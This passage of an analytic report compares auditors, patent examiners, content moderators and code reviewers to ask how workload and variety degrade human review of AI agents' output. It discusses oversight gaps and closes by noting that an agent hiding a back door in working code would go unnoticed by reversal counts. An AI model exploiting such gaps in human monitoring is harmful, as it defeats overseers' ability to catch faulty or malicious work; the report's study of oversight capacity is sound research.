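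When an office was distracted in this way, the healthy clients waited 3.3% longer for their audit reports than in the previous year and paid 1.5% less. They also inflated their earnings by 0.2% to 0.3% of total assets, or $2 million to $3 million for a company with $1 billion in assets. Investors reacted less strongly to these companies' earnings announcements, as if they trusted the figures less. The effects disappeared once the office could give these clients its attention again.

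This design partly addresses the causation problem, since a healthy company has little influence over whether another client of its auditor gets into trouble. When Afzali and colleagues assigned the distraction scores to offices at random 1,000 times, the effects disappeared, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A local recession is harder to rule out. It could push some of an office's clients into distress and tempt the rest to make their accounts look better than they are, even if the auditors worked as hard as ever.

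The estimated delay also depends on the method. When the researchers reweighted the companies so that those with distracted and undistracted auditors were alike in other respects, the delay shrank from 3.3% to 0.7%. For a report that normally takes 60 days, that is a drop from about two days to less than half a day. The lower fees might mean that the auditors did less work, or that a stretched office had less bargaining power.

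Even so, the result shows a problem that a count of systems would not reveal. The effect remained after Afzali and colleagues controlled for the usual measures of how busy auditors are. A reviewer with five AI agents might cope well until one of them caused an incident, and then neglect the other four. Testing that reviewer in a quiet week would therefore overestimate how many agents the reviewer could cover.

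Afzali and colleagues describe several experiments on auditors under time pressure, which give some idea of what neglect looks like. McDaniel found that auditors became faster but less effective. Asare and colleagues found that auditors ran fewer tests and considered fewer possible explanations for what they saw. In Braun's experiment, auditors stayed focused on the size of the errors but gave less attention to signs of possible fraud. Other researchers found that tight budgets led auditors to sign off on steps they had not finished.

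Evidence from real audits supports this. Lambert and colleagues studied a change in US securities rules that put auditors under more time pressure, and found that quality fell at the companies it affected. The equilibrium objection is weaker here because a regulator imposed the pressure and the auditors did not choose it. These results are about volume, since the auditors had less time for the same kind of work.

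### Clients from many industries

Two audit offices with the same number of clients can differ greatly in how varied those clients are. In 2009, for example, Ernst & Young's offices in Cleveland and San Diego each had 17 clients, but Cleveland's came from ten industries and San Diego's from five.

US audit offices that served clients in more industries tended to have lower audit quality on several measures, especially when the industries were dissimilar. The association was weaker in offices of the four biggest firms. There was no detectable drop in quality when an office was not diversifying to bring in more revenue. This makes it harder to attribute the lower quality to variety itself, because an office that diversifies to grow may also take on more work than it can handle. Other differences between offices could also contribute. For instance, offices in small cities may have to accept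 clients from many industries, and companies there may have less experienced accounting staff.

Dissimilar industries seem to do more harm, so the problem may be the occasional client that is unlike any other the office audits. An auditor with three hospitals can compare them and apply what they learn at one to the others, but an auditor with only one has to learn hospital accounting for a single client.

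If this is right, the diversity score D can rank assignments in the wrong order. Suppose one reviewer has 12 AI agents, three from each of four kinds. D is 0.75, but every agent has two others like it. A second reviewer has nine agents of one kind and three that are each unlike any other. D is only about 0.42, but this assignment would be riskier because of those three agents. A company could therefore give a reviewer several kinds of agent as long as it assigned them in groups of the same kind.

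This is a conjecture, and the records of whole offices can't settle it. Different teams in an audit office may handle the hospitals and the banks, so an office with varied clients does not necessarily have auditors whose own work is varied.

Specialization has its own risk, as Cassell, Hunt and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Hidden Risk of Auditor Industry Specialization*. They compared audit offices by the share of their fees that came from banks. From 2004 to 2007, the banking clients of offices with a larger share had fewer misstatements, faster reports and fewer late filings. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, misstatements became more common among those offices' banking clients, and reports took longer.

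A likely reason is that the specialists' clients all needed help at once. As an invented example, suppose banks normally take up 80% of the hours in one office and 20% in another, and a crisis makes every bank audit take half as long again. The first office needs 40% more hours, while the second needs 10% more and can move staff from its other audits. Cassell and colleagues spoke to one audit manager whose firm had moved them to a large bank during the real crisis.

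To separate the effect of specialization from that of the crisis, the researchers compared how much results changed at specialist and less specialized offices. This removes any lasting differences between the offices and any effect the crisis had on all of them equally. It doesn't rule out that specialists happened to have the banks with the most to hide. But the specialists' clients in other industries also suffered during the crisis, which is easier to explain by a shortage of auditors than by trouble in the banks' own accounts.

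AI agents may also fail together, particularly if they run on the same model. A reviewer who covers only those agents would know them well, but if an update introduced a fault into all of them, that reviewer would have to investigate them all at once. Cassell and colleagues' results from the calm years favor specialization, and they don't conclude that it is bad on average. During the crisis, however, specialist offices had too few people free to help.

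### A plan to publish auditors' workloads

All this research would be easier if accounting firms published their staff's workloads. Afzali and colleagues had to infer effort from fees and delays. In November 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, adopted rules that would have supplied some of the missing data. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics*, firms with at least one larger listed client would have had to report figures in eight areas, including auditors' workload and how much partners and managers took part in an audit.

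The rules, which needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), never took effect. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025) records that the PCAOB withdrew them on February 11, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reports that the board did so after talks with the SEC, whose priorities had changed under the Trump administration. The main US accountants' association welcomed the decision. The Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics* reports that the association had argued the requirements would harm capital markets and investors.

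Both sets of rules stayed on the board's agenda at the time, but it was unclear whether revised versions would follow in the next four years, according to Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*. Investors had wanted the figures to help judge a company's choice of auditor. Researchers could have used them to check whether partners with many clients have less time for each, though the figures would not have solved the problem that partners choose their own workloads.

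### Patent examiners with less time

Patent records, unlike audit records, come with a known time allowance for each item. The US Patent Office sets the hours an examiner should spend on an application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allowance by about 10% to 15%, because senior examiners are expected to work faster. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study how allotted time affects examiners' decisions.

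They collected 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners had handled, and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. An examiner who was lenient throughout their career would therefore not distort the result. The table gives the hours for one simple technology and one complex one. The last column shows how much more often the same examiner granted patents than at grade GS-7, in percentage points. (GS stands for General Schedule, the pay scale for US federal employees.)

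| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 2.8 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 10.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 |

Between GS-7 and GS-14, the time per application falls by about half and the grant rate rises by 19 points, the highest of Frakes and Wasserman's estimates. The rise is as small as 9 points when they account for years of experience or follow only examiners promoted all the way from GS-7 to GS-14. Even 9 points is substantial against an average grant rate of 68%. Using the 19-point estimate, they calculated that the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7.

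The legal rules help explain why giving examiners less time leads to more patents. An examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting an application has to grant it. To find a reason, the examiner usually searches the prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications that may already describe the invention. Showing that an invention is obvious takes especially long, because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents and explain why someone would have done so.

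Frakes and Wasserman found signs that promoted examiners did less of this work. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of cited prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 percentage points, from an average of about 55%. The share of rejection reasons based on obviousness also fell by about 4 points. These changes are small compared with the rise in grants. The citation figure is also a rough measure of searching, because it covers only applications that became patents, and promoted examiners granted a different mix of applications.

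Many AI reviewers work under a rule like the Patent Office's, where an agent's work goes ahead unless someone finds a problem. Reviewers with less time will find fewer problems, and most of their extra errors will be misses. If work can't go ahead until the reviewer establishes that it is safe, a shortage of time should instead cause false alarms and delays. This last prediction is inferred from how the rule works, since the Patent Office has only the first kind of rule.

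### Whether time is the cause

Besides changing examiners' hours, the last two promotions in the table let them sign some or all decisions without a senior colleague's approval, so they may grant more patents because nobody is checking. But 13.5 of the 19 points came before that, over four promotions that did not formally change supervision, though supervisors might still have informally relaxed their checks. Frakes and Wasserman reply that examiners who had become lazy should have cut back on all kinds of rejection, whereas the largest and most consistent fall was in obviousness rejections, which take the longest.

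Experience is another possible explanation. In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat found that more experienced examiners cited less prior art and granted more patents. They compared different examiners at one point in time, so their experienced group contained only people who had stayed in the job. When Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners over time, the grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while the examiner stayed at that grade. Examiners in their ninth year or later at GS-14 had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Experience seems to have made examiners stricter, except when a promotion raised their grant rate.

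The evidence that less time changed examiners' decisions is therefore fairly strong, but it's less clear that the decisions got worse. The grant rate would also rise if junior examiners had been rejecting sound applications and learned to stop. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. To support this, they looked at whether owners paid the fees that keep a patent in force, since owners tend to abandon patents of little value.

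Patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 were about 21 points less likely to be renewed after four years than those granted at GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight. Extra grants alone can't explain the eight-year figure. Suppose an examiner grants 54 of every 100 applications at GS-7 and 73 at GS-14, which is roughly what Frakes and Wasserman's estimates imply. The 19 additional patents make up 26% of the new total. Even if none of them were renewed, the renewal rate could fall by at most 26 points, provided that the other 54 were as good as before. Something else about the patents or their owners must have changed too. Renewal also depends on commercial value, and a valid patent can be commercially worthless.

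In a later study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) used a measure closer to validity. They examined secondary drug patents, which protect features such as how a patient takes a drug instead of its active ingredient. They used the exact date of every promotion to track the quality of an examiner's patents shortly before and after it. After a promotion, newly issued secondary patents were 10 percentage points less likely to be valid, judged by an indirect marker.

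Promotions had no such effect on patents for active ingredients. Examiners can search for a chemical structure quickly, so losing time should matter less for these patents. A general loss of care after promotion would probably have affected both these and secondary patents. The validity of secondary patents returned to its earlier level within a year, even though the examiners' hours stayed lower. Examiners may have learned to work faster, or the promotion itself may have disrupted their work for a few months, in which case lost time caused less of the drop.

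In 2010, the Patent Office gave all examiners two more hours per application, and the validity of secondary drug patents rose. Because the extra time did not depend on promotions, this helps rule out changes in supervision or status as explanations. But all examiners received the hours at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and something else that changed in 2010 could have contributed.

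Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving patent examiners 50% more time would lower the share of invalid secondary drug patents by 10 percentage points. They calculate that the savings would cover the cost of the extra hours, because invalid drug patents keep cheaper generics off the market and lead to expensive lawsuits. The case for more time would be weaker for inventions that nobody intends to copy, since mistakes there are less expensive. Similarly, slow review makes more sense for an AI agent that can delete a database than for one that drafts meeting notes.

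An older study by Cockburn, Kortum and Stern, in *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003), looked at patents whose validity had come before the US appeals court that hears patent cases. It found no evidence that the examiner's workload or experience when the patent was issued affected the chance that the court would find it invalid. A court ruling is a much better measure of whether a patent should exist than payment of a renewal fee. But very few patents reach an appeals court, and owners seldom pay to defend one they expect to lose. If the patents that rushed examiners wrongly grant are mostly obviously weak ones, many of them would never reach court.

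The Patent Office has since changed how it sets examiners' time. Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing* reports that examiners now get extra time for applications with certain features, such as more than 20 claims (the separate statements of what the inventor wants to protect). AI reviewers could similarly get more time for long or complicated transcripts, instead of the same three minutes for every transcript.

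### Specialist and generalist examiners

Patent examiners also differ in how varied their work is. Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, studied this using 2.7 million applications and more than 12,000 examiners. For each application, they calculated what share of the examiner's other applications from that year belonged to the same narrow technical category. If an examiner had 50 applications and 20 were in one category, the share for each of those 20 would be 19/49, or 39%. The average share across all of an examiner's applications is almost exactly one minus the diversity measure D.

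Patent examiners who were one standard deviation more specialized had a grant rate about 3 percentage points lower and made applicants narrow their claims slightly more. Righi and Simcoe suggest that specialists find relevant prior art more easily because they know the field. Specialists' applications also took slightly longer from assignment to final decision, although that interval includes waiting time as well as working time.

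Righi and Simcoe found strong evidence that managers don't assign applications at random within each art unit, a group of examiners who cover one field. Earlier researchers had often assumed that they did. In about a quarter of Righi and Simcoe's tests, applications of the same type went to the same examiners far more often than they would by chance. Specialists may therefore grant fewer patents because the applications in their fields are weaker, rather than because they specialize, and Righi and Simcoe treat the 3-point difference as a description, not as proof of cause and effect.

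The uneven assignment also matters for the research on promotions, which depends on examiners receiving similar applications before and after they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman got almost the same results when they adjusted for changes in technology. Righi and Simcoe also found that examiners became more specialized with seniority, but specialists granted fewer patents, so growing specialization is unlikely to explain why promoted examiners granted more.

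Righi and Simcoe also compared applications that the same examiner received in the same year, which holds the examiner's skill, strictness and pay grade nearly constant. If familiarity with a narrow category made examiners better at finding reasons to reject, they should have granted patents less often in their main category than in ones they rarely saw. The difference was close to zero.

That is evidence against a large effect of familiarity, but only over a narrow range. The classification has more than 150,000 categories, and an examiner who knows one probably understands its neighbors. Examiners in an art unit also share a field, so even the least specialized of them has less varied work than someone who reviews both coding agents and driverless cars. The comparison is also made within a single year's assignment. If a varied workload made an examiner worse at everything, including their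 main category, their grant rates could still be the same across categories, and the harm would not show up in the comparison.

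## Field studies of content moderators

Content moderators, who decide which posts may stay on a social media platform, often have seconds for each post, while patent examiners have hours for each application. For moderators, a miss is a harmful post left up, and a false alarm is a harmless post taken down. As in transcript review, software picks out many of the items and a person judges them against a written policy. Some moderators review a very high volume of posts, covering many kinds of violation from several parts of the world.

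### How a moderation queue works

Posts enter a moderator's queue when a user reports them or software flags them. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, explains that software then ranks the posts by how severe the harm could be, how quickly they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. The moderator either leaves the post up, or acts against it and records which policy it broke.

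In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million items of content in the EU, excluding advertisements and sales listings, and 81% of them were removed automatically, without a moderator. The automated share was 99% for spam but only 11% for violence and incitement. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) summarizes research showing that the cases left to people are often the most complex and distressing ones.

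Automation can therefore raise moderators' error rate without making them any worse at the job. Suppose a moderator reviews 50 easy items and 50 hard ones, and gets 2% of the easy items and 20% of the hard items wrong. The overall error rate is 11%. If software takes over 40 of the easy items, the rate rises to 17%, although the moderator reviews fewer items and is just as accurate on each kind.

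Moderators usually have targets for both speed and accuracy. A second reviewer checks a sample of their decisions to measure accuracy, but small samples make this measure unreliable. If the target is 95% and the reviewer checks 50 decisions, a moderator whose true accuracy is exactly 95% will fall short of the target 46% of the time by chance.

### Nineteen seconds per item

For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India in depth and watched moderators work over shared screens to study how they make decisions. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that these moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each if they took no breaks. The items came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East.

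*Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025) also reports that employers expected at least 95% accuracy. A moderator who only just met that target would make 75 wrong decisions in a shift. Moderators other than these 16 faced time pressure too. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews from separate fieldwork in India, reports that moderators have targets for quantity and quality and often have to make decisions within a few seconds.

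The moderators saved time partly by choosing the quickest action. One said she "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". De-ranking, which makes a post less visible, took four steps on her screen, while removing a post took two. She skipped items that software or users had flagged for de-ranking, so impersonations and similar posts often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

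Two extra steps can matter at this pace. If 10% of the 1,500 items deserve de-ranking and each extra step takes two seconds, choosing the right action every time would take ten minutes of a shift, enough time to review about 31 other items.

On some platforms, removing a post took fewer steps than de-ranking it, which made moderators more likely to remove posts that they should only have de-ranked. Patent examiners erred towards approval when they had less time, because rejecting an application takes longer. In both jobs, hurried reviewers seem to favor the action that takes the least work, so the design of the tool may determine which errors they make. If approving an AI agent's command takes one keystroke and rejecting it requires a written explanation, reviewers who are short of time would probably approve some commands they should reject.

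Moderators also relied on software instead of their own judgment. Chatterjee and colleagues watched one moderator, who had been told to leave no highlighted words on a profile, remove them without considering their context. The software often separated items from the surrounding conversation, which made it harder to tell a joke from abuse. This looks like a loss of sensitivity, because the moderators were no longer using the information that distinguishes harmful posts from harmless ones.

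Over time, moderators also reduced long policies to a short list of clear violations that they could remember. High volume and variety probably worsen each other's effects here. At 19 seconds per item, spending 30 seconds looking up a rule takes the time for more than one and a half other items. Moderators will therefore usually have to rely on memory, which is harder if they cover many policies. A reviewer with three minutes per item could look up the rule and still have time to apply it. Variety could therefore do much more harm at high volume than at low volume, though the study did not test this.

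Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that moderators aim for plausible decisions rather than consistent ones. The researchers did not measure how many decisions were wrong, and all the moderators they describe worked under pressure, so there was no comparison with people who had more time. They say there is little data on whether working conditions affect moderators' decisions.

### Facebook's error rate in 2018

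*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) reports that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged in November 2018 that moderators made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases. By 2020, users and software were flagging more than three million items a day on Facebook, and about 15,000 people were moderating Facebook and Instagram. If people reviewed all three million, a 10% error rate would mean 300,000 mistakes a day.

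Dividing the items by the moderators gives 200 a day each, or 280 per shift if everyone worked five days a week. That is less than a fifth of the load in India and leaves about 100 seconds per item. Facebook's moderators apparently had more time per item than the Indian moderators, yet made at least twice as many errors as the Indian targets allowed.

Extra time may still have helped. The 15,000 people also had to review Instagram's items, and a target doesn't measure how many errors people actually make. The two sets of employers may also have counted errors differently. Zuckerberg did not say how many of the mistakes were misses and how many were false alarms. Barrett recommended doubling the number of moderators, partly to give them more time for difficult decisions. That would probably help, but these figures can't show how much.

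### Languages and appeals in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official language. In the first half of 2025, Meta had 635 people reviewing content in German for Facebook and Instagram, three in Estonian, three in Latvian, one in Maltese and none in Irish. About 4,600 others worldwide reviewed content that requires no particular language, such as nudity. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that TikTok had nobody dedicated to Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024.

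Dividing work by language can make it more varied in other ways. A team of 635 can assign people to separate policy areas, but a single Maltese reviewer may have to handle every kind of violation that requires knowledge of Maltese. With ten equally common kinds, that reviewer's diversity score would be 0.90, while a German reviewer who specialized in one would score zero.

Meta does not publish error rates for its human reviewers, so it is unclear whether the Maltese reviewer makes more mistakes. It does publish the share of automated actions that it later reversed in each language. Maltese had the highest rate, at 24.7%, but the rate was 23.1% for Italian, which had 343 reviewers, and 6.4% for Estonian, which had three.

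The figures on appeals also mix people's decisions with those of software. Facebook users appealed against about 2.25 million removals of ordinary content, and Meta restored 786,034 items, or 35%. The percentages below are calculated from Meta's counts for some of the main categories:

| Reason for removal | Removals that were automated | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |
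| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 54% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| All reasons | 81% | 35% |

Fewer than one appeal in five succeeded in the three categories where people made at least half of the removals. Most appeals succeeded in the fraud category, where software made slightly more than half of the removals. People may make fewer false alarms than software, or whoever handles an appeal may be reluctant to overrule a colleague. The kinds of content also differ between categories. The percentages are approximate because some restorations followed appeals from an earlier period.

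Complaints about content that Meta had left up are better evidence of misses. Users who had reported ordinary content made 1.94 million such complaints, and Meta then removed 190,252 items, or 10%. The 10% covers only disputed decisions, so it isn't a miss rate either.

The EU-wide totals have the same problem. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the Digital Services Act took effect. Independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, but those cases were probably more debatable than most.

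The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users previously needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach Meta's tool for reporting illegal content, and that Meta must cut this to two. An increase in reports after this change would not mean that Meta's moderators had become worse.

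Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined eight platforms' first transparency reports in the EU's standard format, covering the second half of 2025. They found problems in the data from all eight. X, for example, listed more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total.

A moderation system can have a high accuracy rate and still miss nearly all violations. YouTube reported that automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, meaning that it caught fewer than two in every thousand violations.

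Staffing changes do not measure workloads either. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, compared with 6,354 in its October 2024 report. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 between March and August 2026.

TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and 94.1% of those removals involved no human review. The rest come to about 1,640 removals per moderator, or roughly 13 per working day. But moderators also watch videos they leave up, so someone who removes 13 a day may have watched hundreds. Without the total number of reviews, nobody can tell whether the remaining moderators have more to do than before.

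### Specialist and general queues

Moderation can also be much slower and more specialized. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 people from the in-house moderation team of a medium-sized platform they call FanBase in 2020. Users chose a category for each report, and each category had its own queue. After six months, moderators picked a specialization. More experienced staff could form squads for subjects such as extremism, cybercrime and spam.

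FanBase expected established moderators to handle 500 reports a week. If they spent 40 hours on this, they had almost five minutes per report, 15 times as long as the moderators in India had. They could ask colleagues for a second opinion, and did so before deleting a very large chat room.

One moderator could recognize gore in about two seconds, but reports of extremism often took much longer because moderators had to examine the context. Review times would vary widely in a queue that mixed these categories, and in Bartolucci and Vivo's model that variation lengthens waits.

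Sorting items by violation would probably save little switching time. If a moderator reviewed 1,500 items a shift in random order from ten equally common categories, the category would change about 1,350 times. Rogers and Monsell measured a delay of a fifth of a second per switch in students, and at that rate the moderator would lose four and a half minutes. Having fewer rules to remember would probably help more. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a separate queue for each violation and rulebooks that moderators can consult quickly.

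Specialist queues also have drawbacks. A post can break several rules, so a moderator looking for spam might overlook a threat in the same message. Specialists in disturbing material may get no relief from it. In UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, a moderator describes a team leader who gave all sexually explicit content to the worker the leader believed was most skilled at reviewing it.

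FanBase let moderators opt out of types of content. Two moderators whom UNI interviewed could also switch off the most disturbing material, but doing so often left them with little or no work and no pay for that time.

Neither Roberts and colleagues nor Chatterjee and colleagues compared the accuracy of specialist and general queues. Comparing FanBase with the Indian employers would not show whether the type of queue affects accuracy, because their moderators also differed in time per item, support from managers and freedom to make decisions. A platform could test this by sending a random sample of items to both kinds of queue, allowing the same time for each item, and having auditors judge the decisions without knowing which queue each came from.

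### Pay, distress and the auditor's verdict

Moderators who review more violent posts have less time for each and also see more violence, so an increase in errors could come from haste or distress. Of the 206 moderators in UNI's survey, 81% said that their employer needed to do more to support their mental health. UNI is a union federation campaigning for better conditions, and its respondents may not be typical.

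Pay is another factor. Many moderators told UNI that productivity bonuses made up as much as half their income. Moderators paid this way may skip difficult items even when they are able to judge them. If so, paying for difficult decisions might reduce errors without cutting volume.

Managers may also give the most work to the best people. A moderator in Portugal told UNI that some workers handled three or four times as much content as others, with the heaviest loads on the evening shift. Managers said they put the good workers there for this reason. The busiest moderators might then make no more errors than the rest, even if the extra work makes their decisions worse. The same could be true of audit partners who take on only as many clients as they can handle.

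Rules and targets also change. A moderator in Colombia described a quality standard that changed every month, and one in Tunisia said daily video targets had more than doubled in a year. If accuracy falls when both change, a researcher can't tell whether the moderators were rushed or were still following the old rules.

Moderators' accuracy is usually measured by how often they agree with an auditor, and auditors make mistakes too. If a moderator and an auditor are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on only 90.5% of yes-or-no decisions. The moderator would then appear to miss a 95% target that they had met. Barrett found that disputes with quality-control reviewers took up moderators' time and attention.

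Measured accuracy can instead be too high when moderators and auditors share the same habits. The moderator who removed every highlighted word would get a perfect score from an auditor who applied the same instruction, even if many of the words were harmless. If more work pushed both of them towards the same shortcut, measured accuracy could stay level or rise while their decisions got worse.

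## Records of people reviewing AI agents and driverless cars at work

Software developers leave detailed records of how they review code that AI agents write. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, anyone can propose a change to a program. A reviewer can approve it, request changes, or comment without giving a verdict. GitHub keeps the verdicts, dates and comments, so researchers can follow one reviewer for months, much as Frakes and Wasserman followed patent examiners through their promotions.

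Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used these records to find out whether people become less demanding as they review more AI-written code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes from AI agents in public projects. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, nearly all on code from GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex or Cursor.

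People approved the change 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the time in the last tenth. By then, they also requested changes half as often (5.6% of the time, compared with 11.2%) and wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

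### Earned trust, workload or habituation

In the same repositories, approval of AI-written changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers probably did not become more lenient in general, because they should then have approved more human-written changes too. But the rates would have moved the same way if the agents had improved, or if people had given agents the routine work and kept the harder changes for themselves.

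Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. For each of 343 reviewers, they estimated how approval depended on the number of reviews completed and on the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them, but rose with the date for only 46%. If the agents' code had improved for everyone at once, the date should have mattered more. However, a reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and half of the 400 reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two effects. Some reviewers may also have been giving the agents their tasks. If they learned to write clearer instructions, the code would have improved with their experience.

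The typical size of a change stayed about the same, so shorter changes don't explain why reviewers approved more. But size is only a rough guide to how hard a change is to review, since even a short one can be difficult.

Three explanations remain. Reviewers may have learned from good results that the agents deserved more trust. They may have had too much to review. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews, which is called habituation.

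The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which is the main sign of overload. Most of that was probably waiting, which suggests a growing queue. But nobody measured how many changes each reviewer had waiting, and slower reviews were not reliably more likely to end in approval.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation, combined with a growing workload, as an explanation. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. Yu and colleagues argue that if the reviewers had merely come to trust the agents, they would have approved more changes but inspected each one as closely as before.

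This argument's weakness is that comments are a poor measure of how closely reviewers read. A reviewer who reads good code carefully has little to say about it. Reviews without a verdict also consist of comments by definition, so a reviewer who switches from commenting to approving will usually write fewer comments, however closely they read. Better code would therefore lead to more approvals and fewer comments, just as habituation would.

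The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't settle the question. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones. If the share of sound changes rose from 22% to 41%, approvals would rise from about 28% to about 42% even if the reviewer stayed just as careful. If the share of sound changes stayed at 22%, the same rise could mean that the reviewer now approved about 29% of faulty changes, almost three times as many as before. Seeding similar faults early and late in each person's reviews would show whether reviewers had become less careful.

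### Reviewers who covered two or more agents

Of the 400 reviewers, 108 had reviewed code from at least two agents. They look like the ideal group for studying diversity, but Yu and colleagues used them to check whether improvements in a single agent could explain the rise in approval. Among those with enough reviews, approval rose by 9.8 percentage points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. The similar figures suggest that the change was in the reviewers. (For Cursor, approval fell by 10.3 points, but that figure comes from only ten reviewers.)

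Only one or two people had reviewed more than one agent often enough for a direct comparison, so the figures for Copilot and Devin come mostly from different people. Yu and colleagues call the check underpowered.

In some cases, reviewers with several agents became lenient faster. Approval of Devin's code rose by 3.8 points among all its reviewers and by 8.7 among those with several agents. For Codex, the figures were 1.8 and 9.4. These estimates are very imprecise, so they don't establish that variety makes reviewers less careful. The 95% confidence interval for all Codex reviewers runs from −6.4 to +9.6 points. People who try several agents may also be more enthusiastic about AI to begin with.

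Even a much larger group would say little about covering different types of work, since all of these agents write code.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of code changes they completed, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 changes by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21 changes a month to 44. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

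The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The company coped largely by using AI reviewers:

| Share of code changes that received | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
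| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the increase in code that no human reviewed, because the total number of changes also grew. Of every 100 changes in the earlier period, 11 had no human review. The later period had 3.1 times as many changes, so the comparable figure is 32% of 310, or 99, which is nine times as many.

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for close review, similar to the one in Turan's model, and to review the rest less closely. But a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, and AI reviewers may already have raised the points a person would have made.

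Changes also took longer to complete. Among those a human reviewer commented on, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from first draft to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The delay across all changes returned closer to its initial level, but only because a growing share of them skipped this kind of review. A manager who looked at the overall delay might have thought that reviewers had caught up.

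The clearest change in reviewers' work was in volume. However, the number of repositories also roughly doubled, and He and colleagues do not report how many each reviewer covered. Review could therefore have become lighter partly because reviewers were working on more programs, or on less similar ones.

### What reversals can detect

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly even though there was less human review. Developers often undo a change that visibly breaks a product, so much more broken code would probably have led to more reversals. Human reviewers may have been catching little that automated checks would have missed.

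He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes were followed by more repairs. In the week after an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The difference between these increases is too small to suggest that AI-written code needed more fixing.

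Counting reversals misses many other kinds of harm. Developers often repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it. At this company, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold while all changes per developer rose 1.8-fold, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Working code can also be hard to maintain or easy to attack. If an agent hid a back door in a working program, the reversal rate would not change until someone found it.

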